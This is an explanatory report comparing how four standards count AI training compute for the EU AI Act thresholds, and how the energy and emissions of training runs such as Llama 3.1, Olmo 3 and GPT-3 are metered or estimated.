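Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) wrote *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* for policymakers, and they worry that technical ambiguities will become loopholes. Their basic rule is to count everything that went into the final system. They exempt resources that are free and open to everyone, and work done only for safety.

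The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts for advice on the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues wrote its study on compute. Their annex is a proposal for official guidance and builds on the Forum's brief. It has a test for doubtful cases, which counts a computation if the answer to either question is yes:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

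In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it will enforce the Act. Its general rule, which applies to the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, so the same model can have two different totals.

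The table compares the four standards. "No rule" means the standard does not address the item. Most entries for Casper and colleagues follow from their general rule.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues | European Commission (10²⁵ threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | No rule | Include, unless free and open | Exclude if reusable for other models | Include, unless publicly accessible |
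| Discarded samples | No rule | Include | Exclude | Include |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | No rule | Include | Include | Include, under the general rule |
| Training teacher and reward models | No rule | Include, unless free and open | Exclude, unless they train together with the main model | Exclude |
| Merged models | Include all parts if further training joins them | Include, unless free and open | Include, with a shared base counted once | Include |
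| Activation recomputation | Exclude | General rule does not settle it | No rule | Exclude |
| Failed branches | Exclude | Include if upstream of the final system | Exclude | Exclude |
| Safety work | No rule | Exclude if only for safety | No exemption | Exclude evaluations and red-teaming, include safety training |
| Numerical precision | Count all formats equally | General rule does not settle it | Count all formats equally | Count all formats equally |

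### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. Producing it takes only forward passes, but there can be many of them. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team, estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pretraining compute, and calls this an extreme case. If data generation added the same proportion to another model's pretraining compute, the total would cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold once pretraining exceeded 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

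Developers usually filter the training data they generate. The European Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute used to generate all 100 samples counts, because the developer needed them to find the ten.

Erben and colleagues would count none of the compute used to generate synthetic data. They compare synthetic data to text by human authors, since a developer can store it and use it to train any number of models. They also point out that the compute behind each sample depends on how selectively the developer filters. A developer who keeps the best of 100 answers would have used ten times as much compute per kept sample as one who keeps the best of ten.

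Outsiders may be unable to reconstruct the compute used to generate training data. For example, seventeen models, many of them closed, produced the answers in UltraFeedback, a public dataset for training models on preferences. Erben and colleagues also do not want to put a company that generates its own data at a disadvantage to one that buys it.

These are good practical arguments, but they fit poorly with the AI Act. Recital 111 counts synthetic data generation toward the cumulative total, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. The European Commission follows the recital but exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing a dataset it had generated.

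### Teacher and reward models

In distillation, a small student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher, as Meta's Llama 3.2 1B did. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) calls this routine at major AI companies and gives Google's Gemini Flash models as an example.

Distillation uses compute in three separate steps: training the teacher, running it to produce outputs, and training the student. Training the teacher can take far more compute than training the student. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but took only 3% as much compute to train.

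Casper and colleagues call leaving out the teacher's compute a "distillation loophole". A developer could train a very large model, keep it internal and release only a student with a low compute figure. The loophole matters most for teachers that are never released, because a released teacher has its own compute figure.

The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues also exclude it if the teacher is frozen, arguing that nobody can yet measure how much of it contributes to better data for the student. Counting it would also add the same compute to every student's total. If a teacher took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and had ten students, it would add 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to their combined totals.

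Erben and colleagues include the teacher's forward passes when the student learns from the teacher's logits, but exclude them when the teacher writes text for the student to learn from. They consider logits specific to one training run. But for a fixed text, a frozen teacher produces the same logits whatever state the student is in, so by the second question of their test, the passes that produce them should be excluded too.

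Erben and colleagues use the example of Tülu 405B, a model that the Allen Institute for AI trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Several models answer a set of prompts, another model grades the answers, and training then makes the better answers more likely. Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to produce the answers and grades because these would be useful to other developers.

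This stage includes forward passes through a frozen copy of the model to measure how likely each answer was before the stage began. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens of data, these passes and the training together take about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the model's original training.

A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the reward model. It doesn't mention the forward passes that produce the scores, but these contribute to the language model's capabilities, so the Commission's general rule includes them. Erben and colleagues also exclude the reward model's training, and they include the forward passes of a frozen reward model.

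### Merged models and failed branches

Developers sometimes average the parameters of several models to make a new one. When the models share a base, Erben and colleagues count the base once and add the compute specific to each version. If the base took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and two specialised versions each took another 10²⁴, the merged model's total is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the two versions' full totals would count the base twice and give 14 × 10²⁴.

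Erben and colleagues use a different rule when a model starts from the parameters of several existing ones, for instance as the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. They count only the largest existing model, because combining models adds less capability than the sum of their compute suggests. Ten models of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would count as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although training them took 9 × 10²⁵. They recognise that developers could hide compute this way but have seen no evidence of it. The European Commission prevents this by counting the compute used to produce all the parameters that go into the new model.

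Failed branches are versions and experiments that the developer abandons. The Frontier Model Forum excludes them because the final model contains no explicit information from them. The European Commission also excludes work that improves a model only through what people learn from it.

Counting all of this work would greatly increase the totals. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82.2% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3, excluding data generation, so the full project took 5.6 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs. Epoch AI found that final training runs also made up a minority of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. A total that included every experiment would depend heavily on how much research a company did, so two companies could report very different figures for identical models.

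Some cases lie between a failed branch and a discarded sample. Suppose a developer trains four versions of a model in parallel. The European Commission counts all four if the developer averages them, but its guidelines do not make clear whether all four count if the developer releases the best and deletes the others. The three deleted versions look like failed branches, yet the developer needed them to find the best one, which is the reason the Commission gives for counting discarded samples.

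### Recomputation, safety work and precision

Activation recomputation saves memory and leaves the model unchanged, so the Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both exclude it. The annex by Erben and colleagues has no rule on recomputation. Their formula based on parameters and tokens excludes it, but their hardware-based formula includes it if the developer measures utilisation as HFU rather than MFU.

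Casper and colleagues exempt safety-only work so that a threshold does not discourage developers from doing it. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety techniques are often hard to separate from those that improve capabilities, and one technique can do both. The European Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as purely diagnostic, but includes any training that updates the parameters. The Commission's rule is easier to check than one based on purpose, because you can tell from logs whether a computation changed the model but not why the developer ran it.

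Three of the standards count every operation equally, whatever the number format. Erben and colleagues depart from their own rule when they discuss BitNet, a design whose parameters take up about one bit each. They suggest that the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token could fall to 0.16, which they get by dividing 6 by 38.3, the factor by which BitNet reduces energy use. But using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations, and under this formula a BitNet run of 10²⁵ operations would be reported as about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

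### Narrow and broad rules

The main argument for narrow rules is that developers can apply them with records they already have. Most of the calculation needs only the model's size and the number of training tokens, and the total describes the arithmetic that shaped the released model. A developer who uses another company's model to generate data may be unable to find out how much compute went into that model.

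Narrow rules are not always simpler, however. If training, data generation and evaluation run on the same GPU, its utilisation log does not show which was running. To exclude one of them, a developer has to run it on separate GPUs or keep additional records. For this reason, Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators avoid excluding specific techniques, although their annex excludes several.

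Broad rules make it harder for developers to lower their reported compute by moving work from one category to another. Under a narrow rule, a developer could shorten pretraining and use the saved compute on a teacher model or synthetic data. Casper and colleagues concede that strict accounting has drawbacks. It requires records from every earlier project that contributed to a model, including projects a company may have finished years before it knew it would need the records.

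Small items are less of a problem because the standards allow approximations. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together account for less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. The European Commission allows a 30% margin on the estimate as a whole.

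### The reported cost of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 became the best-known example of how much it matters which computation counts as training. In the model's technical report, DeepSeek (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context length | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
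| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Casper and colleagues criticise the figure because it covers only part of the work behind the model. DeepSeek acknowledges this in the introduction to its report, where it says the costs exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to find out how much it matters.) In the abstract, DeepSeek omits this caveat and says the GPU-hours cover the model's "full training", so someone who reads only the abstract could easily misunderstand the number.

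DeepSeek did not mention in that sentence that its cost table also has no entry for training a DeepSeek-R1 model. It used material from this model to train DeepSeek-V3 to reason during post-training. The 5,000 hours of post-training may not include the time the R1 model took to generate answers.

The criticism is therefore fair as an objection to using $5.576 million as the cost of developing the model, but DeepSeek did not conceal the missing research. How incomplete the figure is depends on the standard:

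- The Frontier Model Forum, Erben and colleagues and the European Commission would all leave out failed experiments, as DeepSeek did.
- The European Commission would add the forward passes that generated private training data, but not the training of the R1 model.
- Casper and colleagues would add the R1 model's training and the earlier research that fed into DeepSeek-V3.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how large these additions would be. If the ratio of development work to final training had been the same as for Olmo 3, the total would have been about $31 million, but the two projects may have differed greatly.

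### One project under four standards

Suppose a developer releases a model after the following work. An internal teacher model generated the synthetic data, which the developer has not published. The recomputation took place during pretraining and is listed separately.

| Work, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP | Amount | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
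|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Private synthetic data | 2 | 0 or 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Failed branches | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recomputation | 2 | 0 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | 0 |
| Training the teacher | 8 | 0 or 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21.5 | 8.5 to 18.5 | 18.5 to 21.5 | 8.5 or 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP? | | Depends on items without a rule | Yes | Depends on recomputation | Yes |

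Casper and colleagues put the project well above the threshold, and counting failed branches and recomputation does not change that result. The teacher model alone accounts for 8 of the 18.5 to 21.5 units.

The European Commission's total exceeds the threshold by only 5%. Publishing the synthetic data would lower the total to 8.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. The 30% margin could also allow a developer to report a total below the threshold. If the true total is 10.5 × 10²⁴, an estimate as low as 8.1 × 10²⁴ is accurate enough, provided the developer reached it in good faith and documented the method.

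The Frontier Model Forum's brief leaves the answer open. It treats models as separate if no training has joined them, which suggests leaving the teacher out of the count. It has no similar rule for synthetic data, and counting it is enough to cross the threshold.

Under Erben and colleagues' approach, the result depends on how the developer treats recomputation. The parameter-based formula gives 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a hardware-based estimate that includes recomputation gives 10.5 × 10²⁴. Averaging the two, as they propose, gives about 9.4 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. They would also count the computation used to produce the teacher's logits if the student had learned from those instead of the teacher's text. If producing the logits had also taken 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the average would be above the threshold.

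### Why reinforcement learning strains the rules

Reinforcement learning used to be a small part of training. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, so a developer could leave out the later stages and still have a reasonable total. For R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, DeepSeek then used about a fifth as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining the base model.

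Evidence from 2026 suggests the share can be larger, though it varies a lot. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* estimates how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to about 28% for those with 680 million. These are very small models, and performance changed little near the optimum, so the exact percentages are uncertain, although the trend towards a larger share was more robust.

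Composer 1.5, a coding model from the company Cursor, is an extreme case. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing firm Digital Applied, says Cursor disclosed that it had spent more compute on reinforcement learning than had gone into pretraining the base model. This account is second-hand, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes public data on the scaling of reinforcement learning as thin.

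The larger reinforcement learning's share of compute, the more it matters whether a report counts rollouts, the answers that the model generates during that stage. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, 2 to generate it and 6 to train on it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts 10, which includes running a reference model. Counting only the training pass would leave out 25% of the first total and 40% of the second.

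In some systems, generating the training data takes far more compute than learning from it. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it, so counting only the compute for parameter updates would leave out more than 99% of the total.

Some methods also train a value function, a second network that predicts how well an answer will turn out. The European Commission does not count this training. If the value function is as large as the main model and processes the same tokens, training it takes another 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The Commission would then count 8 of every 14 FLOP.

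Rollouts are also hard to separate from synthetic data. A developer can have a model answer thousands of questions, keep the correct answers and train the model on them. If this happens in a continuous loop, Erben and colleagues count the compute used to generate the answers, because the answers depend on the model's current state. If the developer saves the answers and trains on them a month later, they resemble a reusable dataset, which Erben and colleagues exclude. The forward passes could be identical in both cases. The European Commission avoids this problem by counting both, as long as the data stays private.

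Compute is also harder to count when developers mix training stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* adds ordinary training text to the reinforcement-learning batches, so the same stage contains some tokens that take 8 FLOP per parameter and others that take 6. A developer therefore has to log the two kinds of token separately.

Even with agreed rules, the two estimation methods can give very different results for reinforcement learning. The reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained with DPO and then with reinforcement learning, during which the training GPUs processed about 18.7 billion tokens. Morrison and colleagues report the GPU-hours, and the other figures below are calculated from those hours and the formulas above.

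| Measure | Pretraining | DPO and reinforcement learning | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 1.05 million | 96,561 | 9% |
| FLOP, from parameters and tokens | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²¹ (reinforcement learning only) | 0.5% |

At the usual assumed utilisation of 30%, the 96,561 GPU-hours would give 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, about 21 times the estimate from tokens. The token-based estimate is somewhat too low because it omits DPO, attention over answers that averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and any rollouts the developers generated but did not train on. But most of the gap probably comes from low utilisation. The training GPUs were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for the model to finish answering, and generation took about eight times as long as the training step that followed.

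For reinforcement learning, a developer needs measured utilisation rather than a default taken from pretraining. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models that Thomson Reuters developed from Alibaba's open Qwen models, applies the European Commission's hardware-based formula and treats the GPUs that scored the model's answers as a separate block. Utilisation was lower and more variable during reinforcement learning than in the other stages.

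## How is the energy of a training run measured or estimated?

A developer with access to the machines can meter the electricity that a training run uses. Anyone without meter readings has to estimate, either by multiplying GPU-hours by power and PUE or by dividing the training compute by the number of operations a chip performs per joule. (A joule is one watt for one second, and 3.6 million joules make a kilowatt-hour.)

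### Metering the machines

A meter records only the equipment that draws power through it, so its position matters:

| Position of the meter | Equipment it covers |
|---|---|
| Sensor on the GPU board | The GPU and its memory |
| Server | GPUs, processors, memory, fans and network cards |
| Power distribution unit (PDU) | All the equipment it feeds, including network switches |
| Uninterruptible power supply (UPS) | All the computing equipment behind it |
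| Connection to the grid | The whole building, including cooling |

In *AI, Climate, and Regulation*, Ebert, Alder and colleagues (2024) recommend measuring energy use at the servers. They expect readings at the power distribution unit (PDU) and the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) to differ little, because data centres typically have no other equipment between the two.

The GPU's own power sensor is the easiest to read. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) estimated the energy used to train OLMo, an earlier series of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They logged GPU power on one server at sub-second intervals throughout each run, then multiplied the result by the number of servers. They call their energy figures a lower bound because they metered only the GPUs.

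Frequent readings are necessary because power changes quickly. In the OLMo runs, it varied between about 15% and 85% of the hardware's maximum. On a large cluster, all the GPUs may pause together, for instance to save a checkpoint. This can cause sudden swings of tens of megawatts across the data centre, according to Meta's Llama 3 paper, as quoted on Willison's blog.

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) compares power readings from the sensors of two GPU models with those from external meters on the whole server. The readings were almost perfectly correlated (R² above 0.99). Under a steady load, they differed by a constant amount, which was the base power of the rest of the server.

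That result raises a question about the factor of 1.74 that Morrison and colleagues used for Olmo 3 to add servers and networks to the GPU readings. Using a multiplier treats the other equipment's power as proportional to the GPU's, so it adds 481 watts for a GPU drawing 650 watts but only 96 for one drawing 130. If the rest of the server draws roughly constant power, the factor adds too little for GPUs that spend much of their time waiting. The test covered only two GPU models, neither of them the H100 used for Olmo 3, so the size of this error is unknown.

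### GPU-hours, power and PUE

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give the usual formulas for energy and emissions:

kWh = hours × number of processors × average watts per processor × PUE ÷ 1,000

tonnes of CO₂e = kWh × kg of CO₂e per kWh ÷ 1,000

CO₂e stands for CO₂ equivalent, which includes other greenhouse gases weighted by their warming effect. For GPT-3, OpenAI gave the team the running speed and power draw of its V100 GPUs and the data centre's PUE. The team did not have the carbon intensity of the electricity, so it used the US average.

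| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ (24.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 3,600 s) | 3.55 million GPU-hours |
| Computing energy | 3.55 million hours × 0.33 kW | 1,170 MWh |
| Data centre energy | 1,170 MWh × PUE of 1.10 | 1,287 MWh |
| Emissions | 1,287 MWh × 0.429 kg per kWh | 552 tonnes |

Most outsiders don't know the average power, so they use the chip's rated power instead. This rating, the thermal design power (TDP), is a worst-case figure from the manufacturer. A chip uses some electricity just to stay on and more when its transistors switch, so it draws less than its rated power while it waits for data or for other chips.

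The size of the error depends on the kind of work. Dividing the energy that Morrison and colleagues report for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models by the GPU-hours, and then removing the factors for servers and building, gives the average power of each H100:

| Stage | Average power per GPU | Overestimate with the rated 700 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | 647 W | 8% |
| Further training of the reasoning version | 488 W | 43% |
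| Further training of the instruction-following version | 380 W | 84% |

The averages for the later stages are low because of reinforcement learning. The GPUs that generated answers drew about 600 watts, but those that updated the model spent most of their time waiting and drew 130–220 watts. GPU-hours alone would understate the difference in energy between the two versions. Starting from the shared base, the reasoning version took 13.5 times as many GPU-hours as the instruction-following one and 17 times as much energy.

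Rated power can also be too low an estimate, because it covers only the chip. Patterson and colleagues measured the power of whole systems, including memory, fans, host processors and network interfaces. Google's TPU v3, rated at 450 watts, averaged 283 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the rest of the system. The V100, rated at 300 watts, averaged 325. For the V100, using rated power would omit the rest of the server but overstate the chip's own draw, and the two errors would nearly cancel.

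The PUE adds a smaller uncertainty. The Allen Institute trained most of its OLMo models in a Texas data centre whose operator gave a PUE range of 1.1 to 1.2, depending on how busy the building was. Morrison and colleagues used 1.2 in their 2025 study, so their energy figure could be up to 9% too high.

Online calculators apply the same method, with default values for whatever the user doesn't know. Patterson and colleagues tested two of them on models for which they had better data. Estimates from the ML Emissions Calculator were 0.53 to 1.64 times their own results, and those from Green Algorithms were 0.91 to 2.42 times.

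### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers all three sizes of the model, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter version and a power of 700 watts per GPU:

30.84 million hours × 0.7 kW = 21.6 million kWh, or 21.6 GWh

Meta describes the 700 watts as peak power "adjusted for power usage efficiency" (PUE). But 700 watts is exactly the H100's rated power, so that figure can't include a PUE above 1. Meta may have applied one later, when it calculated emissions. Its figure of 8,930 tonnes of CO₂e for 21.6 million kWh works out to 0.414 kg per kWh, and the ratio is nearly the same for the two smaller models. That could be the grid's carbon intensity with no PUE applied or, for example, an intensity of 0.376 multiplied by a PUE of 1.1.

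Meta's explanation of the method does not settle this. In *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, a question on the model's Hugging Face page, mrchrisadams points out that the model card links to a paper that appears to be about Google. The post also quotes Meta's Llama 2 paper, which explains more clearly that Meta used the GPUs' rated power and left out the electricity used by the network, the rest of the servers and cooling.

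The whole data centre probably used much more than 21.6 GWh. The table below uses the average GPU power and the two overhead factors from Olmo 3's base model, which was also trained on H100s.

| Equipment included | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs at rated power | 30.84 million × 0.7 kW | 21.6 GWh |
| GPUs at Olmo 3's average power | 30.84 million × 0.647 kW | 20.0 GWh |
| GPUs, servers and network | 20.0 GWh × 1.74 | 34.7 GWh |
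| Whole data centre | 34.7 GWh × 1.2 | 41.7 GWh |

The 41.7 GWh estimate is rough because Meta's servers and buildings may be more efficient than the ones in Texas. It is almost twice the model card's figure, and almost all of the difference comes from equipment other than the GPUs. Replacing the rated power with a measured average changes the result by only 8%.

### Dividing FLOP by operations per joule

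Someone who knows the training compute but not the GPU-hours can use the chip's efficiency. One watt is one joule per second, so dividing a chip's FLOP/s by its watts gives the number of operations per joule:

energy in joules = training compute ÷ (FLOP/s ÷ watts)

An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s and a rated power of 700 watts, which gives 1.41 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B would take 7.5 GWh, about a third of the 21.6 GWh estimated from GPU-hours. Both estimates assume 700 watts per GPU, but the first also assumes peak speed, and Meta's GPUs averaged only about 35% of that over the 30.84 million GPU-hours.

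The error is larger for GPT-3. A V100's peak speed of 125 teraFLOP/s and rated power of 300 watts give an estimate of 209 MWh. The measured speed and power give 1,170 MWh before PUE, 5.6 times as much.

Ranking two chips by their specifications can put the less energy-efficient one first. Based on peak speed and rated power, the V100 should perform 1.5 times as many operations per joule as the TPU v3. But when Patterson and colleagues used speed and power measured on large language models, the TPU v3 was twice as efficient as the V100.

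*Hugging Carbon* (2026) uses a more elaborate version to estimate emissions:

emissions = F × (P ÷ θ) × PUE × A × carbon intensity

- F is the training compute.
- P is the rated power of one GPU.
- θ is the throughput of one GPU.
- A is a factor for restarts, communication and other delays.

The number of GPUs and their utilisation cancel out of the energy estimate. In the full derivation, a GPU running at half its peak speed takes twice as long but draws half the power, so it uses the same energy. The paper describes θ as sustained throughput, but its example for the A100, 312 teraFLOP/s, is the chip's 16-bit peak. The factor A therefore has to account for any extra energy that slow or waiting GPUs use.

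### Predicting power from MFU

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, a study from the Technical University of Berlin, reports measurements that can test this assumption. It aims to let developers estimate the power draw of a planned run from its MFU, which training simulators can calculate before the run starts.

The researchers did almost 3,000 training runs, each on a single GPU. They used six GPU models from NVIDIA and AMD and combined three model families, three number formats, seven batch sizes and two sequence lengths. They repeated each combination four times. For each GPU model, they then fitted a straight line that predicts power from MFU.

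With one line per GPU model, the average error was about 10%, ranging from 3.5% on NVIDIA's L4 to 13.7% on AMD's MI210. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the average error to about 1%. However, the 1% was measured on the same data used to fit the lines, and each line was fitted to at most six combinations (three models and two sequence lengths), so the error for a new model could be larger.

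A line fitted to predict power draw from model FLOPs utilization (MFU) on one GPU model does not work for another. An extra percentage point of MFU added 4.49 watts on the A100 but only 1.21 watts on the MI210.

Power falls much less than MFU when a GPU has little arithmetic to do:

| GPU | MFU, batch of 1 | Power, batch of 1 | MFU, batch of 128 | Power, batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.4% | 189 W | 28.1% | 307 W |
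| L40 | 0.4% | 200 W | 31.8% | 315 W |
| MI210 | 1.2% | 72 W | 44.3% | 148 W |

These measurements contradict the assumption that utilisation cancels out. If the MFU of a run on A100s falls from 28% to 14%, the run takes twice as long. Interpolating between the two averages in the table suggests that power falls from 307 watts to about 247, so the energy used rises by around 60%. A calculation with rated power would double the energy estimate, while the formula in *Hugging Carbon* would leave it unchanged unless the factor A captured the slowdown.

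The study leaves out much of what happens in a large run. It used a single GPU, so it did not capture the time GPUs spend waiting for each other. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off the faster attention programs that most developers use. They did not test the H100 or any newer GPU. A developer could use their method to replace rated power in an estimate, but only after measuring the GPU model in question.

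### Location-based and market-based emissions

Meta gives two emissions totals for training Llama 3.1 405B, 8,930 tonnes and zero. The first is location-based and uses the average carbon intensity of the grid that supplies the data centre. The second is market-based and accounts for the clean electricity Meta has bought. Meta matches all its electricity use with renewable energy, so its market-based total is zero for every model, however much electricity training used.

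Companies usually claim such purchases through renewable energy certificates, each of which represents one megawatt-hour of clean generation. Patterson and colleagues explain that the clean power doesn't have to be generated where or when the company uses electricity. Under the rules in force when they wrote, a company could offset a megawatt-hour used in Georgia in July with one generated in Montana in November.

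Google also calculates a stricter figure that counts only the clean energy it bought on the same local grid for the same hour. In December 2020, the grid supplying its Iowa data centre emitted 0.478 kg per kWh, and Google's wind contracts reduced the net figure to 0.080. The table applies both values to Llama 3.1 405B to show how much the choice between them matters.

| Accounting method | Kg of CO₂e per kWh | Emissions from 21.6 GWh |
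|---|---|---|
| Location-based, from Meta's figures | 0.414 | 8,930 tonnes |
| Location-based, Iowa in December 2020 | 0.478 | 10,300 tonnes |
| Iowa, after hourly matching with local clean energy | 0.080 | 1,730 tonnes |
| Market-based, from Meta's figures | 0 | 0 tonnes |

The argument for crediting purchases is that they can fund new wind and solar farms. Long-term contracts make a project easier to finance by guaranteeing its income for years. Buying a certificate from a plant that would have run anyway doesn't reduce emissions. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, concede that nobody can trace which electricity reaches a data centre, but consider the overall effect the same.

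The location-based emissions total is more useful for comparing training runs because it still depends on the electricity used. Readers also need the kilowatt-hours to tell whether a low total comes from an efficient run or a clean grid. *OLMo* (2024), the report on the first models in that series, uses a carbon intensity of zero for a supercomputer that runs on renewable power, so the resulting emissions are zero however much energy is used.

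### Estimating thousands of models

*Hugging Carbon* covers 5,227 Hugging Face models with more than 5,000 downloads each by August 2025. The team used published emissions or energy figures where they existed, and otherwise estimated them from an estimate of the training compute. Where the location was unknown, they used the global average of 0.445 kg of CO₂ per kWh.

The team estimate the total at 60,000 tonnes of CO₂e, plus or minus 24,000. This covers only the training of the released versions and excludes experiments, failed runs, hardware manufacture and use of the models. It also excludes closed models, which they think probably emitted more than the open ones.

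The estimate is based on little data. Of the 6,638 repositories the team had before removing duplicates, about half listed at most a parameter count. Only 15 of the 5,227 models had a published figure for electricity use.

The team checked the method by comparing its estimates with the developers' own figures for 292 models, after excluding 46 other disclosures as unreliable or implausible. In one of the excluded disclosures, the reported emissions from training a text-moderation model were 0.04 grams, which corresponds to about a second of GPU time. After the team also removed the largest and smallest errors, the median error was 32% and the average 42%. About 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed figure, and 82% were within a factor of three.

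| Model | Estimate | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 25 tonnes | 24.7 tonnes |
| OLMoE | 30 tonnes | 18 tonnes |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,010 tonnes | 1,900 tonnes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,176 tonnes | 8,930 tonnes |

Many of the developers' figures are estimates too. Meta calculated the figures for its Llama models by multiplying GPU-hours by rated power, so a close match shows that *Hugging Carbon* can reproduce that calculation, not how much electricity the data centre used. The 292 models are also better documented than the rest of the sample.

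The paper proposes emissions per unit of training compute as a standard measure, but the unit it reports seems to be wrong. It gives an average of 0.13 tonnes per exaFLOP (10¹⁸ FLOP) for language models. At that rate, training Llama 3.1 405B would have emitted almost 5 million tonnes, more than 80 times the paper's total for all 5,227 models. If the unit is kilograms instead, the result is about 4,900 tonnes, which is plausible.

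### Experiments and hardware manufacture

Accounts of individual models include different parts of the work:

| Account | Source of the energy figure | Experiments | Hardware manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Measured speed and power | No | No |
| BLOOM | Energy logs, including idle time | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 | GPU-hours at rated power | No | No |
| OLMo series, 2025 | Metered GPU power | Yes | Yes |
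| Olmo 3, 2026 | Metered GPU power, plus a factor for servers | Yes | Yes |

BLOOM, an open 2022 model with 176 billion parameters, had the most complete account of energy and emissions at the time. Luccioni and colleagues counted the electricity used for training, the electricity the cluster used while idle, and the emissions from making the hardware. The two Allen Institute studies adopted their approach to hardware emissions and also counted the experiments that came before the final runs.

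| Part of the work | OLMo series, 2025 | Olmo 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 312 tonnes (63%) | 647 tonnes (15%) |
| Experiments and failed runs | 159 tonnes (32%) | 2,757 tonnes (65%) |
| Generating training data | Not listed | 675 tonnes (16%) |
| Hardware manufacture | 22 tonnes (4%) | 172 tonnes (4%) |
| Total | 493 tonnes | 4,251 tonnes |

(The 312 tonnes are what remains of the 2025 total after subtracting the other two items.)

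Experiments' share of GPU-hours doubled from 41% in the 2025 study (680,000 of 1.65 million) to 82%. Morrison and colleagues describe the increase as from about 50% of total compute to 82%, but the 50% compares experiments with the final training runs, not with the total.

One reason is that Olmo 3 had more training stages, and each needed its own experiments. Experiments made up 68.5% of the GPU-hours for pretraining and more than 91% for every post-training stage. For example, a final preference-training run is short, but the team tried many versions before choosing one.

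The newer total is 8.6 times the older one, partly because the older one, from the 2025 study, counted only the power of the GPUs and not the rest of the servers. Multiplying that study's energy by the same factor of 1.74 would raise its total to about 840 tonnes, and the newer total would then be five times as high.

The figure for generating data is less certain than the others. The team generated the data on Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD chips, and assumed an average of 200 watts per processor. Combining that power with the Texas data centre's overhead factors and carbon intensity gives the 675 tonnes, so the team apparently applied the Texas values to Frontier.

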